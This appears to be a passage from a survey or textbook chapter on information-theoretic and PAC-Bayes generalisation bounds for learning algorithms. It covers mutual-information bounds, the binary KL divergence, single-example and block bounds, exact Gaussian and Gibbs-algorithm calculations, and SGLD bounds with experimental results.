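average gap ≤ √( 2σ² · (average over S of D(P(W|S)‖Q)) / n )

With Q = P(W) this is the bound of Xu and Raginsky. Markov's inequality, on the other hand, says that e^X(S) exceeds 1/β with probability at most β. So with probability at least 1 − β over the training set,

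G(S) ≤ [ D(P(W|S)‖Q) + ln(1/β) ] / (nλ) + λσ²/2

The mutual information bound is therefore an averaged PAC-Bayes bound with the best possible prior, P(W).

High confidence adds little to the PAC-Bayes bound. For β = 0.05 the extra term is 3 nats, whereas the tail bounds that use I(W;S) multiply the information by 20. The difference arises because the PAC-Bayes divergence is computed for the observed training set, and is large on exactly the sets from which the algorithm takes a lot of information.

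The average divergence is a fixed number, so the average bound can use the best λ for it. In the PAC-Bayes version, λ has to be fixed before training, but the divergence is known only afterwards. With n = 50,000 and σ = ½, an analyst who expects a divergence of 1,000 nats would choose λ = 0.4, which gives a bound of 0.10 if the guess is right. If the divergence turns out to be 4,000 nats, the bound is 0.25, although the best λ would have given 0.20. An analyst can instead prepare a grid of λ values and add a small term to the bound for choosing among them. Banerjee and Montúfar point out that two published bounds are incorrect because they assume this choice adds nothing to the bound.

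Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou call the averaged bounds *MAC-Bayes*, for "mean approximately correct", in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021). Alquier's survey, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), covers both kinds. *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024) uses the same link between them in statistics, deriving its main theorem from a PAC-Bayes bound in expectation that is optimised using mutual information.

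A PAC-Bayes bound covers the average over the models that the algorithm might output for S. An engineer who trains once and keeps the result needs a *single-draw bound*, which holds with high probability over the training set and the model together. Such bounds usually contain the log-ratio ln[P(W|S)/Q(W)] at the model obtained. They can also use the average divergence, as *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) does, but then the factor 1/β appears again.

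### Measuring the gap by something other than a difference

All the bounds so far limit the difference between true and training loss by a square-root term. They are loose when the training loss is near zero, as it is for most large networks. A loss that is almost always 0 has a small variance, but σ = ½ allows for the largest variance possible.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the *binary KL divergence* makes better use of the training loss:

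kl(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Here q is the average training loss and p the average loss on new data, and the bound is

kl(q, p) ≤ (average over S of D(P(W|S)‖Q)) / n

The largest p that satisfies this inequality is the bound on the true loss. If the training loss is zero and the average divergence is D, that p is 1 − e^(−D/n), which is slightly less than D/n. The table compares the two bounds for D = 1,000 nats and n = 50,000.

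| Average training loss | Bound on true loss, square root | Bound on true loss, binary KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.106 |
| 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.396 |

At zero training loss the bound shrinks as 1/n, a *fast rate*, while the square-root bound shrinks only as 1/√n. However, the mismatch now enters linearly instead of under a square root, so an extra 500 nats raises the bound from 0.020 to 0.030.

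This version can be tight, as two earlier examples show. In the coin example, the training loss is 0.1 and kl(0.1, 0.5) is 0.368 nats, exactly the mutual information, so the bound on the true loss equals its actual value, 0.5. For random labels, fitting them all takes at least ln 10 nats per image. If the weights carried only that much, the bound would be 1 − e^(−ln 10) = 0.9, the true error rate. This version also gives a stronger lower bound on the mutual information. The Inception network's test error of 14.25% on true labels, with no training errors, now implies at least 7,700 nats instead of 2,000.

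Hellström and Guedj look for the best convex function for comparing the two losses, assuming that a known family of distributions bounds the tails of the loss. The best choice is the *Cramér function* of that family, which also describes how unlikely it is for an average of independent draws to stray from its mean. For bounded losses, the Cramér function is the binary KL divergence. For sub-Gaussian losses with a given σ, it is (q − p)²/(2σ²), which gives the square-root bound again. Changing the comparison function therefore cannot improve Xu and Raginsky's bound without further assumptions. Hellström and Guedj also derive bounds for unbounded losses, for example with Poisson or gamma tails.

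The PAC-Bayes version of the binary KL bound adds ln(2√n/β) to the divergence and does not require choosing λ. For n = 50,000 and β = 0.05, the added term is about 9 nats. Nobody has proved that the bound holds without the ln(2√n) part, but if it did, it would be the tightest bound this method could give.

### Information about single examples

The average gap is itself an average of n differences, one for each training example: the loss of W on a fresh example minus its loss on Zᵢ. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, bound each difference separately. This is the earlier proof with a training set of size one, and it gives

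|average gap| ≤ (1/n) · [ √(2σ² I(W;Z₁)) + … + √(2σ² I(W;Zₙ)) ]

The result is never worse than the bound with I(W;S), because for independent examples the single-example terms I(W;Zᵢ) add up to at most I(W;S). It can be much better. When W is a deterministic function of continuous data, I(W;S) is infinite, but the information about any one example can still be small because the others act as noise. (Conditional mutual information, which has its own section, is another remedy for infinite values.)

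The bound can still shrink too slowly. In *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors*, Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023) note that when the algorithm estimates the mean of normal data under squared loss, the bound shrinks as 1/√n while the true gap shrinks as 1/n. They prove faster bounds under a "central condition", which roughly requires that a model with a higher average loss than the best one seldom beats it by much on a single example. These bounds shrink at the rate of the information term rather than its square root.

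Single-example information controls only the average gap. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2022) proves this with an artificial algorithm. The examples are strings of bits, and each model is a way of dividing all possible strings into groups of n. The loss on a string is 1 if its group contains an odd number of ones in total, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm picks a random division in which the training set forms one of the groups.

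All training examples then have the same loss, either 0 or 1, while the loss on new data is close to ½. The gap averages to zero over training sets, but the true and training losses differ by at least ¼ with probability at least one half. Each string belongs to some group in every division, so the model is independent of each individual training example and I(W;Zᵢ) = 0 for all i. A bound built from these terms would be zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that no such bound can exist for the average squared gap, for PAC-Bayes guarantees or for single draws.

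Pairs of examples are enough to avoid the problem. Given a model and one training example, the other training examples must come from the same group, so the model does carry information about pairs. For losses between 0 and 1, Harutyunyan and colleagues prove

average of gap² ≤ 1/n + (1/n²) · (sum over pairs i ≠ k of √(2 I(W;Zᵢ,Zₖ)))

They add that the counterexample is unusual because its training loss is often higher than its true loss. If the training loss never exceeds the true loss, the gap's average absolute value equals its average, so the single-example bound covers both.

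### Blocks of examples and the cost of the reference

A reference distribution is much less useful for single examples than for the whole training set. The golden formula holds for each example, so

average of D( P(W|Zᵢ) ‖ Q ) = I(W;Zᵢ) + D( P(W) ‖ Q )

Summing this over n examples counts the mismatch n times. With 50,000 examples and a mismatch of 500 nats, the mismatch contributes 25 million nats to the sum, and the bound on the gap is at least 15.8. The same reference added only 0.02 to the bound for the whole training set.

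Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, fill in the range between these extremes. They divide S into J blocks S₁ to S_J of m examples each, so that J = n/m, and prove

average gap ≤ √( (2σ²/n) · (sum over blocks of the average of D(P(W|Sⱼ)‖Q)) )

Here P(W|Sⱼ) is the distribution of the model given only block j. A single block, m = n, gives the bound for the whole training set. By the golden formula, the sum equals the information about the separate blocks plus J times the mismatch between P(W) and Q. Smaller blocks never increase the information part, but they increase J, so the mismatch is counted more times. If Q were P(W), blocks of one example would always be best, but with a poor reference larger blocks can give a tighter bound.

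Frey and colleagues illustrate the gain with an algorithm that outputs the mean of n normally distributed numbers with variance 1, under a squared loss capped at 1. The output is a deterministic function of continuous data, so the divergence for the whole training set is infinite for every reference distribution Q. Given only a block of m numbers, the output is still random, so the divergence can be finite. A normal reference centred on the true mean, with variance (n − m)/n², gives an average divergence of m/(2(n − m)) per block. The bound is then ½ · √(1/(n − m)). For n = 100, it is 0.050 with blocks of one example and 0.071 with two blocks of 50.

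This reference distribution uses the true mean, which an analyst would not know. P(W|Sⱼ) also depends on the data distribution, because it averages over the examples outside the block. Frey and colleagues name this dependence on the data distribution as the main obstacle to applying their bound. To use it for a real algorithm, one would first have to bound the block divergences some other way.

The block bound also has no general PAC-Bayes counterpart with a small confidence term. Frey and colleagues show this with an algorithm that first inspects one block. If the block belongs to a preset collection, which happens with probability 1/(n ln n), the algorithm outputs a model that memorises all the other training examples and is wrong on everything else. Otherwise it outputs a model that is never wrong. The memorising model is so rare that the block bound on the average gap still shrinks as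 1/√n, but when it occurs, the gap is close to 1.

The example rules out a bound with confidence term ln(1/β)/n, because such a bound would guarantee a tiny gap even at β = 1/(n ln n). The result holds for every block size whose ratio to n tends to zero. The example is consistent with the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, because on the rare training sets where the algorithm memorises, the divergence for the whole training set exceeds n nats under the same reference.

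## Cases where the information can be calculated exactly

The golden formula splits the average divergence from a reference Q into the mutual information I(W;S) and the mismatch between Q and the marginal distribution of W. In a real problem both parts are unknown, so when a bound is too large, it is hard to tell whether Q was a poor choice, the algorithm really takes that much information from its data, or the step from information to generalisation gap was loose. A few simple problems have a closed form for every term, so one can measure each of these contributions separately.

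### A noisy average of normal data

Suppose each example is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers, with an unknown mean μ and variance v in every coordinate. The algorithm computes the average m(S) of the n training examples and adds normal noise with variance τ² to each coordinate to produce the output W. Given the training set S, W is normal with mean m(S) and variance τ² in each coordinate. Across training sets, m(S) varies around μ with variance v/n, so P(W) is normal with mean μ and variance t² = v/n + τ² in each coordinate.

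For two normal distributions with centres a and b and variances A and B in every coordinate,

D( N(a, A) ‖ N(b, B) ) = (d/2) · [ln(B/A) − 1 + A/B] + ‖a − b‖²/(2B)

where ‖a − b‖² is the squared distance between the centres. Take P(W|S) as the first distribution and P(W) as the second. The squared distance from m(S) to μ is dv/n on average, and with that value all terms except the logarithm cancel:

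I(W;S) = (d/2) · ln(t²/τ²) = (d/2) · ln(1 + v/(nτ²))

The same steps for a reference Q = N(q, s²) give

average divergence = (d/2) · [ln(s²/τ²) − 1 + t²/s²] + ‖μ − q‖²/(2s²)

mismatch = (d/2) · [ln(s²/t²) − 1 + t²/s²] + ‖μ − q‖²/(2s²)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (d/2) · ln(t²/τ²), as the golden formula requires.

With d = 10, v = 1, n = 100 and τ² = 0.01, the mutual information is 5 ln 2 ≈ 3.47 nats. The table compares several reference distributions, with values in nats.

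| Squared distance from q to μ | Variance s² of Q | Mismatch | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 3.47 |
| 0 | 1 | 14.7 | 18.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 5.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 250 | 253 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 19.7 | 23.1 |

In the last two rows the analyst's guess is off by 1 in every coordinate, which is a full standard deviation of a single example. The mismatch is 250 nats for a narrow reference around that guess and about 20 for a wide one. The variance that minimises the mismatch is t² + ‖μ − q‖²/d. With this variance, the mismatch grows only with the logarithm of the error, so an analyst who is unsure of the centre should choose a wide Q.

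An analyst who knows nothing about μ can instead choose Q using half the data. Let Q be a normal distribution centred on the average of the first 50 examples, with variance 0.02. Its average divergence is also 3.47 nats, whatever μ is, and is an upper bound on the information that W gives about the other 50 examples. The bound is 0.07 nats per example, compared with 0.23 for the wide reference in the last row.

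### What happens as the noise disappears

Let the loss be the squared distance between W and an example. The average loss on new data is dv + dv/n + dτ², and the average training loss is dv − dv/n + dτ². With the numbers above these are 10.2 and 10.0. The gap is

2dv/n = 0.2

and the noise has dropped out of it. The mutual information behaves quite differently. Reducing τ² from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises it from 3.47 to 23.1 nats, and at τ² = 10⁻⁶ it is 46.1 nats. When the algorithm adds no noise and simply outputs the average, I(W;S) is infinite.

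Choosing another Q cannot help, because a reference distribution spread over a continuum gives any single output probability zero. The same problem arises for every deterministic algorithm with a continuous output.

A real computer rounds its numbers, which makes the information finite but hardly more meaningful. If the algorithm rounds each coordinate of the average to two decimals, I(W;S) is about 37 nats. Every further decimal adds 10 · ln 10 ≈ 23 nats, so six decimals give about 129 nats, while the generalisation gap stays at 0.2. The extra decimals contain information about the training set that would help someone check whether a suspected set produced this average, but they have almost no effect on the loss.

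### One example at a time

The information about a single example stays finite even without added noise. Given Zᵢ, the variance of W is v(n − 1)/n² instead of v/n, and the calculation above, repeated with these variances, gives

I(W;Zᵢ) = (d/2) · ln(n/(n − 1))

For d = 10 and n = 100 this is 0.050 nats. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* derives this value and uses it to bound the gap. The usual theorem does not apply because the variance of the squared loss grows without limit as w moves away from the data, so no single σ works for every model. The paper instead uses a condition on the loss of a typical output. This gives a bound of 1.43, seven times the true gap. With 10,000 examples the bound falls to 0.14 and the gap to 0.002, so the bound is 70 times the gap.

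For large n, I(W;Zᵢ) is close to d/(2n), so the gap of 2dv/n is almost exactly 4v times this information. Wu and colleagues prove that in this problem mutual information also bounds the gap from below, at the same rate in n. The looseness of the upper bound must therefore come from the step that converts information into a bound on the gap.

Zhou, Tian and Liu (2023), in *Exactly Tight Information-Theoretic Generalization Error Bound for the Quadratic Gaussian Problem*, trace it to the test function in the Donsker–Varadhan formula. The earlier proof uses the loss ‖W − Zᵢ‖². With d = 10 and v = 1 its standard deviation is about 4.5, and nearly all of that comes from the randomness of Zᵢ, which has nothing to do with overfitting. Zhou and colleagues hold Zᵢ fixed and use the difference between the loss on new data and the loss on Zᵢ, as a function of W alone:

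F(W) = dv − ‖Zᵢ − μ‖² + 2(Zᵢ − μ)·(W − μ)

Since W is close to μ, this typically varies by only about 0.6. For the reference they take a normal distribution centred on μ with variance u, where u is the variance of W given Zᵢ. The average divergence is then dv/(2n²u), and the second term of the Donsker–Varadhan formula averages 2λ²dvu. Together they give

average gap ≤ dv/(2n²uλ) + 2λdvu

The best λ is 1/(2nu), which makes the right-hand side equal the true gap, 2dv/n. The variance u cancels, so the result also holds when the algorithm adds noise.

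This reference is not P(W). Its variance is 0.0099 instead of 0.01, which costs a mismatch of 0.00025 nats. P(W) minimises the divergence, but Q also enters the second term, and the best reference for the sum of the two terms can differ from the best one for the information. In this case it hardly matters: with P(W) as the reference the bound is 0.2005. (The formula printed by Zhou and colleagues for that case has n − 1 where the calculation gives n, which would put the upper bound just below the true gap.)

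The exact match depends on the symmetry of the problem. If the coordinates have different variances, the method gives (2/n) · √(d · sum of squared variances), whereas the true gap is (2/n) times the sum of the variances. With n = 100, one variance of 9.1 and nine of 0.1, the method gives 0.58 and the true gap is 0.2. Zhou and colleagues fix this by splitting the squared loss into its coordinates and bounding each separately. Conditioning keeps the information finite in other problems but does worse on this one: according to *Individually Conditional Individual Mutual Information Bound on Generalization Error* (2020), bounds based on conditional mutual information do not shrink here as n grows. To get sharper inequalities, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, relate the average training loss to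 the average loss on new data through a two-valued version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### Finite and countable sets of models

The limit of ln k for an algorithm that chooses among k models has a sharper form, which also covers infinite lists of models. Since I(W;S) = H(W) − H(W|S),

I(W;S) ≤ H(W) ≤ ln k

A deterministic algorithm has H(W|S) = 0, so its mutual information equals the entropy of its output, and its divergence from a discrete reference Q is the code length ln(1/Q(w)). The golden formula then reads

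average code length = H(W) + D( P(W) ‖ Q )

For the rounded average, take a reference Q that gives equal probability to all two-decimal numbers between −10 and 10. Each coordinate then has 2,001 possible values, so describing all ten takes 76 nats. Of these, 37 are the entropy and 39 are the mismatch. The mismatch arises entirely because Q gives probability to averages that the algorithm practically never produces.

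A code can also favour some models over others when there are infinitely many. Xu and Raginsky suggest ranking the models by how promising they look before training and giving the model in position i the probability 6/(π²i²). The code length is then 0.5 nats for the first model, 5.1 for the tenth, 14.3 for the thousandth and 28.1 for the millionth. A uniform reference over a million models gives 13.8 nats for each, so the ranking is better if the algorithm usually picks one of about the first 780 models.

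For binary classifiers with continuous parameters, Xu and Raginsky change the algorithm instead. The learner splits its data in two and uses the first part only to pick a finite shortlist, with one classifier for each way the class can label those examples. It then chooses the shortlisted classifier with the lowest loss on the second part. Thresholds on a line can label 500 points in at most 501 ways. If each part has 500 examples, the choice therefore carries at most ln 501 ≈ 6.2 nats of information about the second part, and the average gap on that part is at most 0.079. In general, with n₁ examples in the first part, the information is at most V · ln(n₁ + 1), where V is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

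Code lengths are also the basis of bounds for compressed neural networks.

### The Gibbs algorithm

In the two cases above the algorithm came first and the analyst then looked for a reference. One can also fix the reference and ask for the algorithm that makes the best use of it. Xu and Raginsky look for the P(W|S) that minimises

average training loss + (1/β) · average divergence from Q

where β > 0 sets the balance between fitting the data and staying close to Q. The solution is the *Gibbs algorithm*, named after a distribution from statistical physics. It draws a model at random with probability

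G_S(w) = Q(w) · exp(−β L_S(w)) / V(S)

where V(S) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes the logarithm of P(w)/G_S(w) and averages it under an arbitrary output distribution P, which gives

D(P‖G_S) = D(P‖Q) + β · (average of L_S under P) + ln V(S)

The first two terms on the right add up to β times the quantity to minimise, and the last term does not depend on P. The minimum is therefore at P = G_S, where the left-hand side is zero.

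At β = 0 the algorithm samples from Q regardless of the data. As β grows, it concentrates on the models with the lowest training loss. With β = 100 and a uniform Q, a model with training loss 0.10 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as one with 0.12.

For losses between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky first use the differential privacy of the Gibbs algorithm to show that the information is at most 2β nats, which limits the generalisation gap to √(β/n). They also cite a better bound of β/(2n). With n = 10,000 and β = 372, the two bounds are 0.19 and 0.019.

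The second bound also limits the loss on new data. An algorithm that always outputs the best model w₀ has a divergence of ln(1/Q(w₀)) from Q, and the Gibbs algorithm does at least as well on the penalised objective. Therefore

average loss on new data ≤ L(w₀) + (1/β) · ln(1/Q(w₀)) + β/(2n)

For 1,000 equally weighted models and n = 10,000, the best choice is β = 372, which gives an expected excess risk of at most 0.037. If Q gives w₀ a probability of one tenth instead of one thousandth, and β is set accordingly, the bound falls to 0.021. A good Q therefore improves the guarantee, and here it also changes which model the algorithm is likely to choose.

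### An exact formula for the gap

The Gibbs algorithm is unusual in that its average gap has an exact expression in terms of information. In 2021, Aminian, Bu and colleagues, in *An Exact Characterization of the Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, proved that

average gap = [ I(W;S) + L(W;S) ] / β

Here L(W;S) is the *lautum information* ("mutual" spelled backwards), the KL divergence from the distribution of independent pairs to that of real pairs. Mutual information is the same divergence with the two distributions swapped, and the sum of the two quantities is the *symmetrised KL information*.

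The proof starts from the sum I + L, in which the terms with P(W) cancel. This leaves the average of ln P(W|S) over real pairs minus its average over independent pairs. For the Gibbs algorithm, ln P(w|s) = ln Q(w) − βL_s(w) − ln V(s). The first and last terms each depend on only one member of the pair, so their averages are the same for real and independent pairs and cancel. The result is β times the difference between the average training loss over independent pairs and over real pairs. For independent pairs, the average training loss equals the average loss on new data, so this difference is the generalisation gap.

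The coin example from the earlier sections is a Gibbs algorithm with a uniform Q and β = ln 9 ≈ 2.197, since e^β/(e^β + 1) is then 0.9. Its mutual information is 0.368 nats and its lautum information is 0.511 nats. Their sum divided by β is 0.4, the true gap.

The formula also implies that the gap is at most β/(2n). The lautum information is never negative, so I(W;S) is at most β times the gap. Inserting this into the theorem for losses between 0 and 1 gives gap ≤ √(β · gap/(2n)). Squaring both sides and dividing by the gap then gives the bound.

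Estimating a mean shows how the two kinds of information relate. With squared loss and Q = N(q, 1), the Gibbs output is normal with variance 1/(2β + 1), and its mean is a weighted average of q and m(S). The table uses normal data with d = 10, v = 1 and n = 100.

| β | Variance of the output given S | I(W;S), nats | L(W;S), nats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.0099 | 3.44 | 6.46 | 0.198 |
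| 5,000 | 0.0001 | 23.1 | 977 | 0.200 |
| 500,000 | 0.000001 | 46.1 | 99,954 | 0.200 |

As β grows, the algorithm approaches the plain average, and I(W;S) and L(W;S) both go to infinity. Their sum divided by β converges to 0.2, whereas bounds of order β/n grow without limit. Aminian and colleagues also show that the sum depends on the data only through their variance, although each term depends on the whole distribution.

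The formula does not require independent examples. It also implies that the average gap of a Gibbs algorithm is never negative, and that the gap on a mixture of data sources is at least as large as the average of the gaps on the separate sources.

In a later paper, *Information-Theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2023) express the same gap through a reference distribution proportional to Q(w) · exp(−βL(w)), where L(w) is the loss on new data. This is the localised prior that Catoni had used. The average divergence from P(W|S) to this reference exceeds I(W;S) by the mismatch, and the divergence in the opposite direction is smaller than L(W;S) by the same amount. The mismatch therefore cancels in the sum, so this reference gives the exact gap although it differs from P(W). However, nobody can sample from it, because it depends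 on the unknown data distribution.

The exact formula has the same practical weakness as I(W;S) because it involves the whole training set. In *Information-theoretic Analysis of the Gibbs Algorithm*, Zhu and Bu (2024) prove that, for a bounded loss and a fixed β, the sum of the symmetrised informations about single examples equals the symmetrised information about the whole set, up to an error that vanishes faster than 1/n. In the same limit, I(W;S) and L(W;S) become equal, as in the first row of the table. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound is then close to β/(4n) for large n, half the older value. The constant cannot be improved, because the gap of a Gibbs algorithm that learns from tosses of a fair coin approaches β/(4n).

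These results assume a fixed β, which limits their relevance to learning. As n grows with β fixed, the output distribution converges to one that does not depend on the training set and still gives some probability to inferior models. To approach the best model, the algorithm needs a β that grows with n, such as the one that minimises the excess-risk bound above, which grows as √n.

### What a better reference can repair

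In the table for the Gibbs algorithm, the algorithm's own Q = N(q, 1) is a bad reference at β = 50. The mutual information is 3.44 nats, but the average divergence from Q is 18.2 nats if q = μ and 23.1 nats if q differs from μ by 1 in every coordinate. The generalisation gap is 0.198 in both cases. A narrower reference near μ, or one fitted to half the data, removes most of the excess over the mutual information.

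No reference distribution can make the bound tight when I(W;S) is large and the generalisation gap is small. Adding noise to the algorithm does not always help. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* describes an algorithm that outputs a direction in the plane. The examples are pairs of standard normal numbers, and the best fit to the training data is the direction of their average, with a gap of √(π/(2n)), or 0.125 for n = 100. A noisy version outputs this direction with probability 0.05 and a uniformly random one otherwise. Its gap is 0.006, but its mutual information is still infinite, because 5% of the time the output is the exact direction of the average.

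Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute such failures to KL divergence ignoring the distance between models. It compares probabilities model by model, so two models that differ in the ninth decimal count as no more alike than any other two. They therefore also study bounds with the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For the plain average of 100 examples in ten dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between the algorithm's output and P(W) is about 0.44 on average, whereas the KL divergence is infinite. These bounds require a limit on how fast the loss changes as the model changes.

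For the ten-dimensional mean, adding noise with τ² = 0.0001 raises the loss on new data by only 0.001 and holds the information at 23 nats. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of coordinates, however. Noise as large as the sampling error of the average leaves ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats per coordinate. If every parameter of the small Inception network behaved like such a coordinate, the weights would hold about 570,000 nats, or 11 for each of the 50,000 training images. The square-root bound is already vacuous at 2 nats per image.

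## Bounds for training with noise

Training a neural network takes thousands of small steps, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of the final weights. But if the algorithm adds random noise to each step, the distribution of a single step is simple. The golden formula then bounds the information in the final weights by a sum of terms, one for each step.

The usual training method is *stochastic gradient descent*, or SGD. At each step it takes a small batch of training examples and computes the gradient g_t of their average loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a short distance the opposite way:

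W_t = W_{t−1} − η g_t

The number η is the step size, also called the learning rate, and one pass through all the training examples is an *epoch*. *Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, or SGLD, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every weight at every step:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η g_t + noise

From here on, σ is the size of this noise, not the sub-Gaussian constant. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so the average gap is at most √(D/(2n)), where D is the average divergence from the reference.

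### A second run as the reference

Let Q be the distribution of the weights in an imaginary run that starts like the real run and adds the same amount of noise, but moves along a predicted gradient ĝ_t instead of the real one. The prediction may depend on the path so far, but not on the training examples.

Suppose both runs have reached the same weights. Their next positions are normal with equal variance, and their centres lie η‖g_t − ĝ_t‖ apart. The KL divergence between two such distributions is the squared distance between the centres divided by 2σ². The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the log-ratio for the path is a sum over steps. Averaging it over real runs gives

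D(real path ‖ reference path) = sum over steps of the average of η²‖g_t − ĝ_t‖² / (2σ²)

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. It holds exactly for a fixed order of batches. With a random order, the right-hand side is an upper bound because KL divergence is convex.

The final weights are one part of the path, and discarding the rest of the path cannot increase the KL divergence. The same sum therefore bounds the average KL divergence of the final weights from Q, and hence I(W;S).

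For example, let the reference run use the average gradient over the whole data distribution. Nobody can compute this gradient, but the golden formula allows it because it does not depend on the training examples. Take 1,000 steps with η = σ = 0.01 and an average squared prediction error of 1, summed over all weights. Each step costs ½ nat, so the total is 500 nats, and with n = 50,000 the average gap is at most

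√(500 / 100,000) ≈ 0.07

Doubling the number of steps raises the bound to 0.10, and halving the noise raises it to 0.14. The number of weights affects the bound only through the prediction error.

Bounding the information in the final weights by the information in the whole path can be very loose. If σ² = 2η/β, the steps are small and the run is long enough, SGLD approaches the Gibbs algorithm with parameter β, whose information about S does not depend on the number of steps. But the sum over the path keeps growing. Negrea and colleagues suspect that practical runs are too short to reach this limit, so they prefer the step-by-step analysis despite the looseness.

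### From the longest possible gradient to a prediction

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, began this line of work. They assumed that no gradient is ever longer than some constant L and proved, in the present notation,

average gap ≤ √( (1/(4n)) · sum over steps of η²L²/σ² )

The same bound follows from a reference run that uses zero as its predicted gradient, so its weights change only through random noise. The full result is slightly tighter. It replaces each term η²L²/(2σ²) with (d/2) · ln(1 + η²L²/(dσ²)), where d is the number of weights, but the two are nearly equal when d is large.

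The theorem covers any output computed from the path, such as an average of the weights over the last steps, and it does not require a convex loss. With the usual choice of σ = √η and a step size that shrinks as 1/t, the bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of steps. The bound's weakness is that L has to cover the worst example at the worst weights. Suppose each batch in the example above has 100 examples. The average gradient over a batch has a squared error of 1 if single gradients have a squared distance of about 100 from their mean. L is then at least 10, the 1,000 steps add up to 50,000 nats, and the bound is 0.71 instead of 0.07.

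*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* applies its single-example bound to SGLD. In each epoch, an example affects only the step whose batch contains it, so the result improves by a factor of √(ln n), but the bound still depends on L.

Negrea and colleagues replaced L with the actual error in predicting the gradient at each step. Their reference run is given m of the n examples, chosen at random, and the positions of the other, hidden examples in each batch. It uses the true gradients of the examples it has and the average gradient of all m in place of each hidden one. The error is zero when a batch contains no hidden examples. Otherwise it depends on how much the gradients of different examples differ, a quantity they call *incoherence*.

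As with any reference that uses part of the data, the divergence limits only the information about the n − m hidden examples. The proof therefore compares the loss on new data with the average loss on those examples alone, and an average over n − m terms fluctuates more than one over n. This changes the divisor in the bound, which the random split again extends to the whole training set:

average gap ≤ √( D / (2(n − m)) )

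Hiding a single example makes the divisor 1, but the divergence shrinks to match. In the running example, 1,000 steps with batches of 100 are two epochs, so the hidden example appears in two steps. Each time, it makes up one hundredth of the batch, which gives a squared error of about 100/100² = 0.01 and adds 0.005 nats to the divergence. The total is 0.01 nats, and the bound is √(0.01/2) ≈ 0.07, the same as before.

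The new reference's predictions can also be computed from the training data, without the unknown average gradient. Its error falls if the training examples' gradients become similar late in training, whereas the average gradient over all data may then differ from all of them. The bound also lets one take the square root for each choice of hidden example and batch order before averaging. Over the first 50 steps, when only one example in ten has appeared in a batch, this gives a bound of 0.005, compared with 0.016 when averaging first.

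For SGLD with full batches, the bound from a reference run trained on half the examples is only √2 times as large as the bound from a run trained on all but one example. But if the number of examples in the reference run stays small as the training set grows, the bound shrinks more slowly.

### What the experiments measured

Negrea and colleagues trained four networks with SGLD on the image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. The table gives average final errors in per cent.

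| Network and data | Epochs | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 15 | 1.40 | 4.12 | 2.72 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 15 | 1.81 | 2.03 | 0.22 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 25 | 8.3 | 10.83 | 2.53 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 6.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |

The squared prediction errors were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared lengths of the gradients, so a reference that predicts the gradients gives a much smaller bound than one that only takes random steps. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the new bound stayed non-vacuous for many more epochs than an earlier bound by Mou and colleagues that uses gradient lengths. However, non-vacuous only means below 100%, and the measured generalisation gaps after five or six epochs were at most 1.1 percentage points.

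The settings show why the bound is still loose. With this network's starting step size of 0.004 and its final β of 55,000, σ is about 0.0004, less than a tenth of η. Each step then costs 55 nats per unit of squared error, against half a nat in the running example. (The theorem as printed has half this cost per step, which does not follow from the noise variance that the paper states and makes the bound too small by a factor of √2.)

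The reference run in this method does not use the path, so it repeats the same error about a hidden example every time that example returns. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) avoids counting this error repeatedly by using a reference run that infers from the past path which of two candidates was the hidden training example. This helps because, by an earlier rule, averaging two reference runs, one for each candidate, gives a divergence at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats larger than that of the better run, however many steps follow. The resulting bounds never exceed 1, even when the network overfits severely.

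### What the noise does to the training loss

A small bound on the gap is not much use if the noise needed to get it stops the network from learning. In the running example, σ = 0.01 is small for one step, but over 1,000 steps the noise accumulates to a standard deviation of 0.32 in every weight unless the gradients pull the weights back, while the starting weights in a layer with 512 inputs are commonly around 0.06 in size.

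Negrea and colleagues trained the convolutional network on MNIST with two noise schedules, whose limits on β differed by a factor of 11. At epoch 5, the run with less noise had a training error of 3.21% and a gap of 0.9 points. The noisier run had a smaller gap, 0.16 points, but a training error of 5.18%. Adding the gap to the training error gives test errors of about 4.1% and 5.3%, so the noisier run produced the worse model despite its smaller gap. They acknowledge that SGLD has difficulty reaching a very low training error at the small step sizes and low β for which their bound is tightest.

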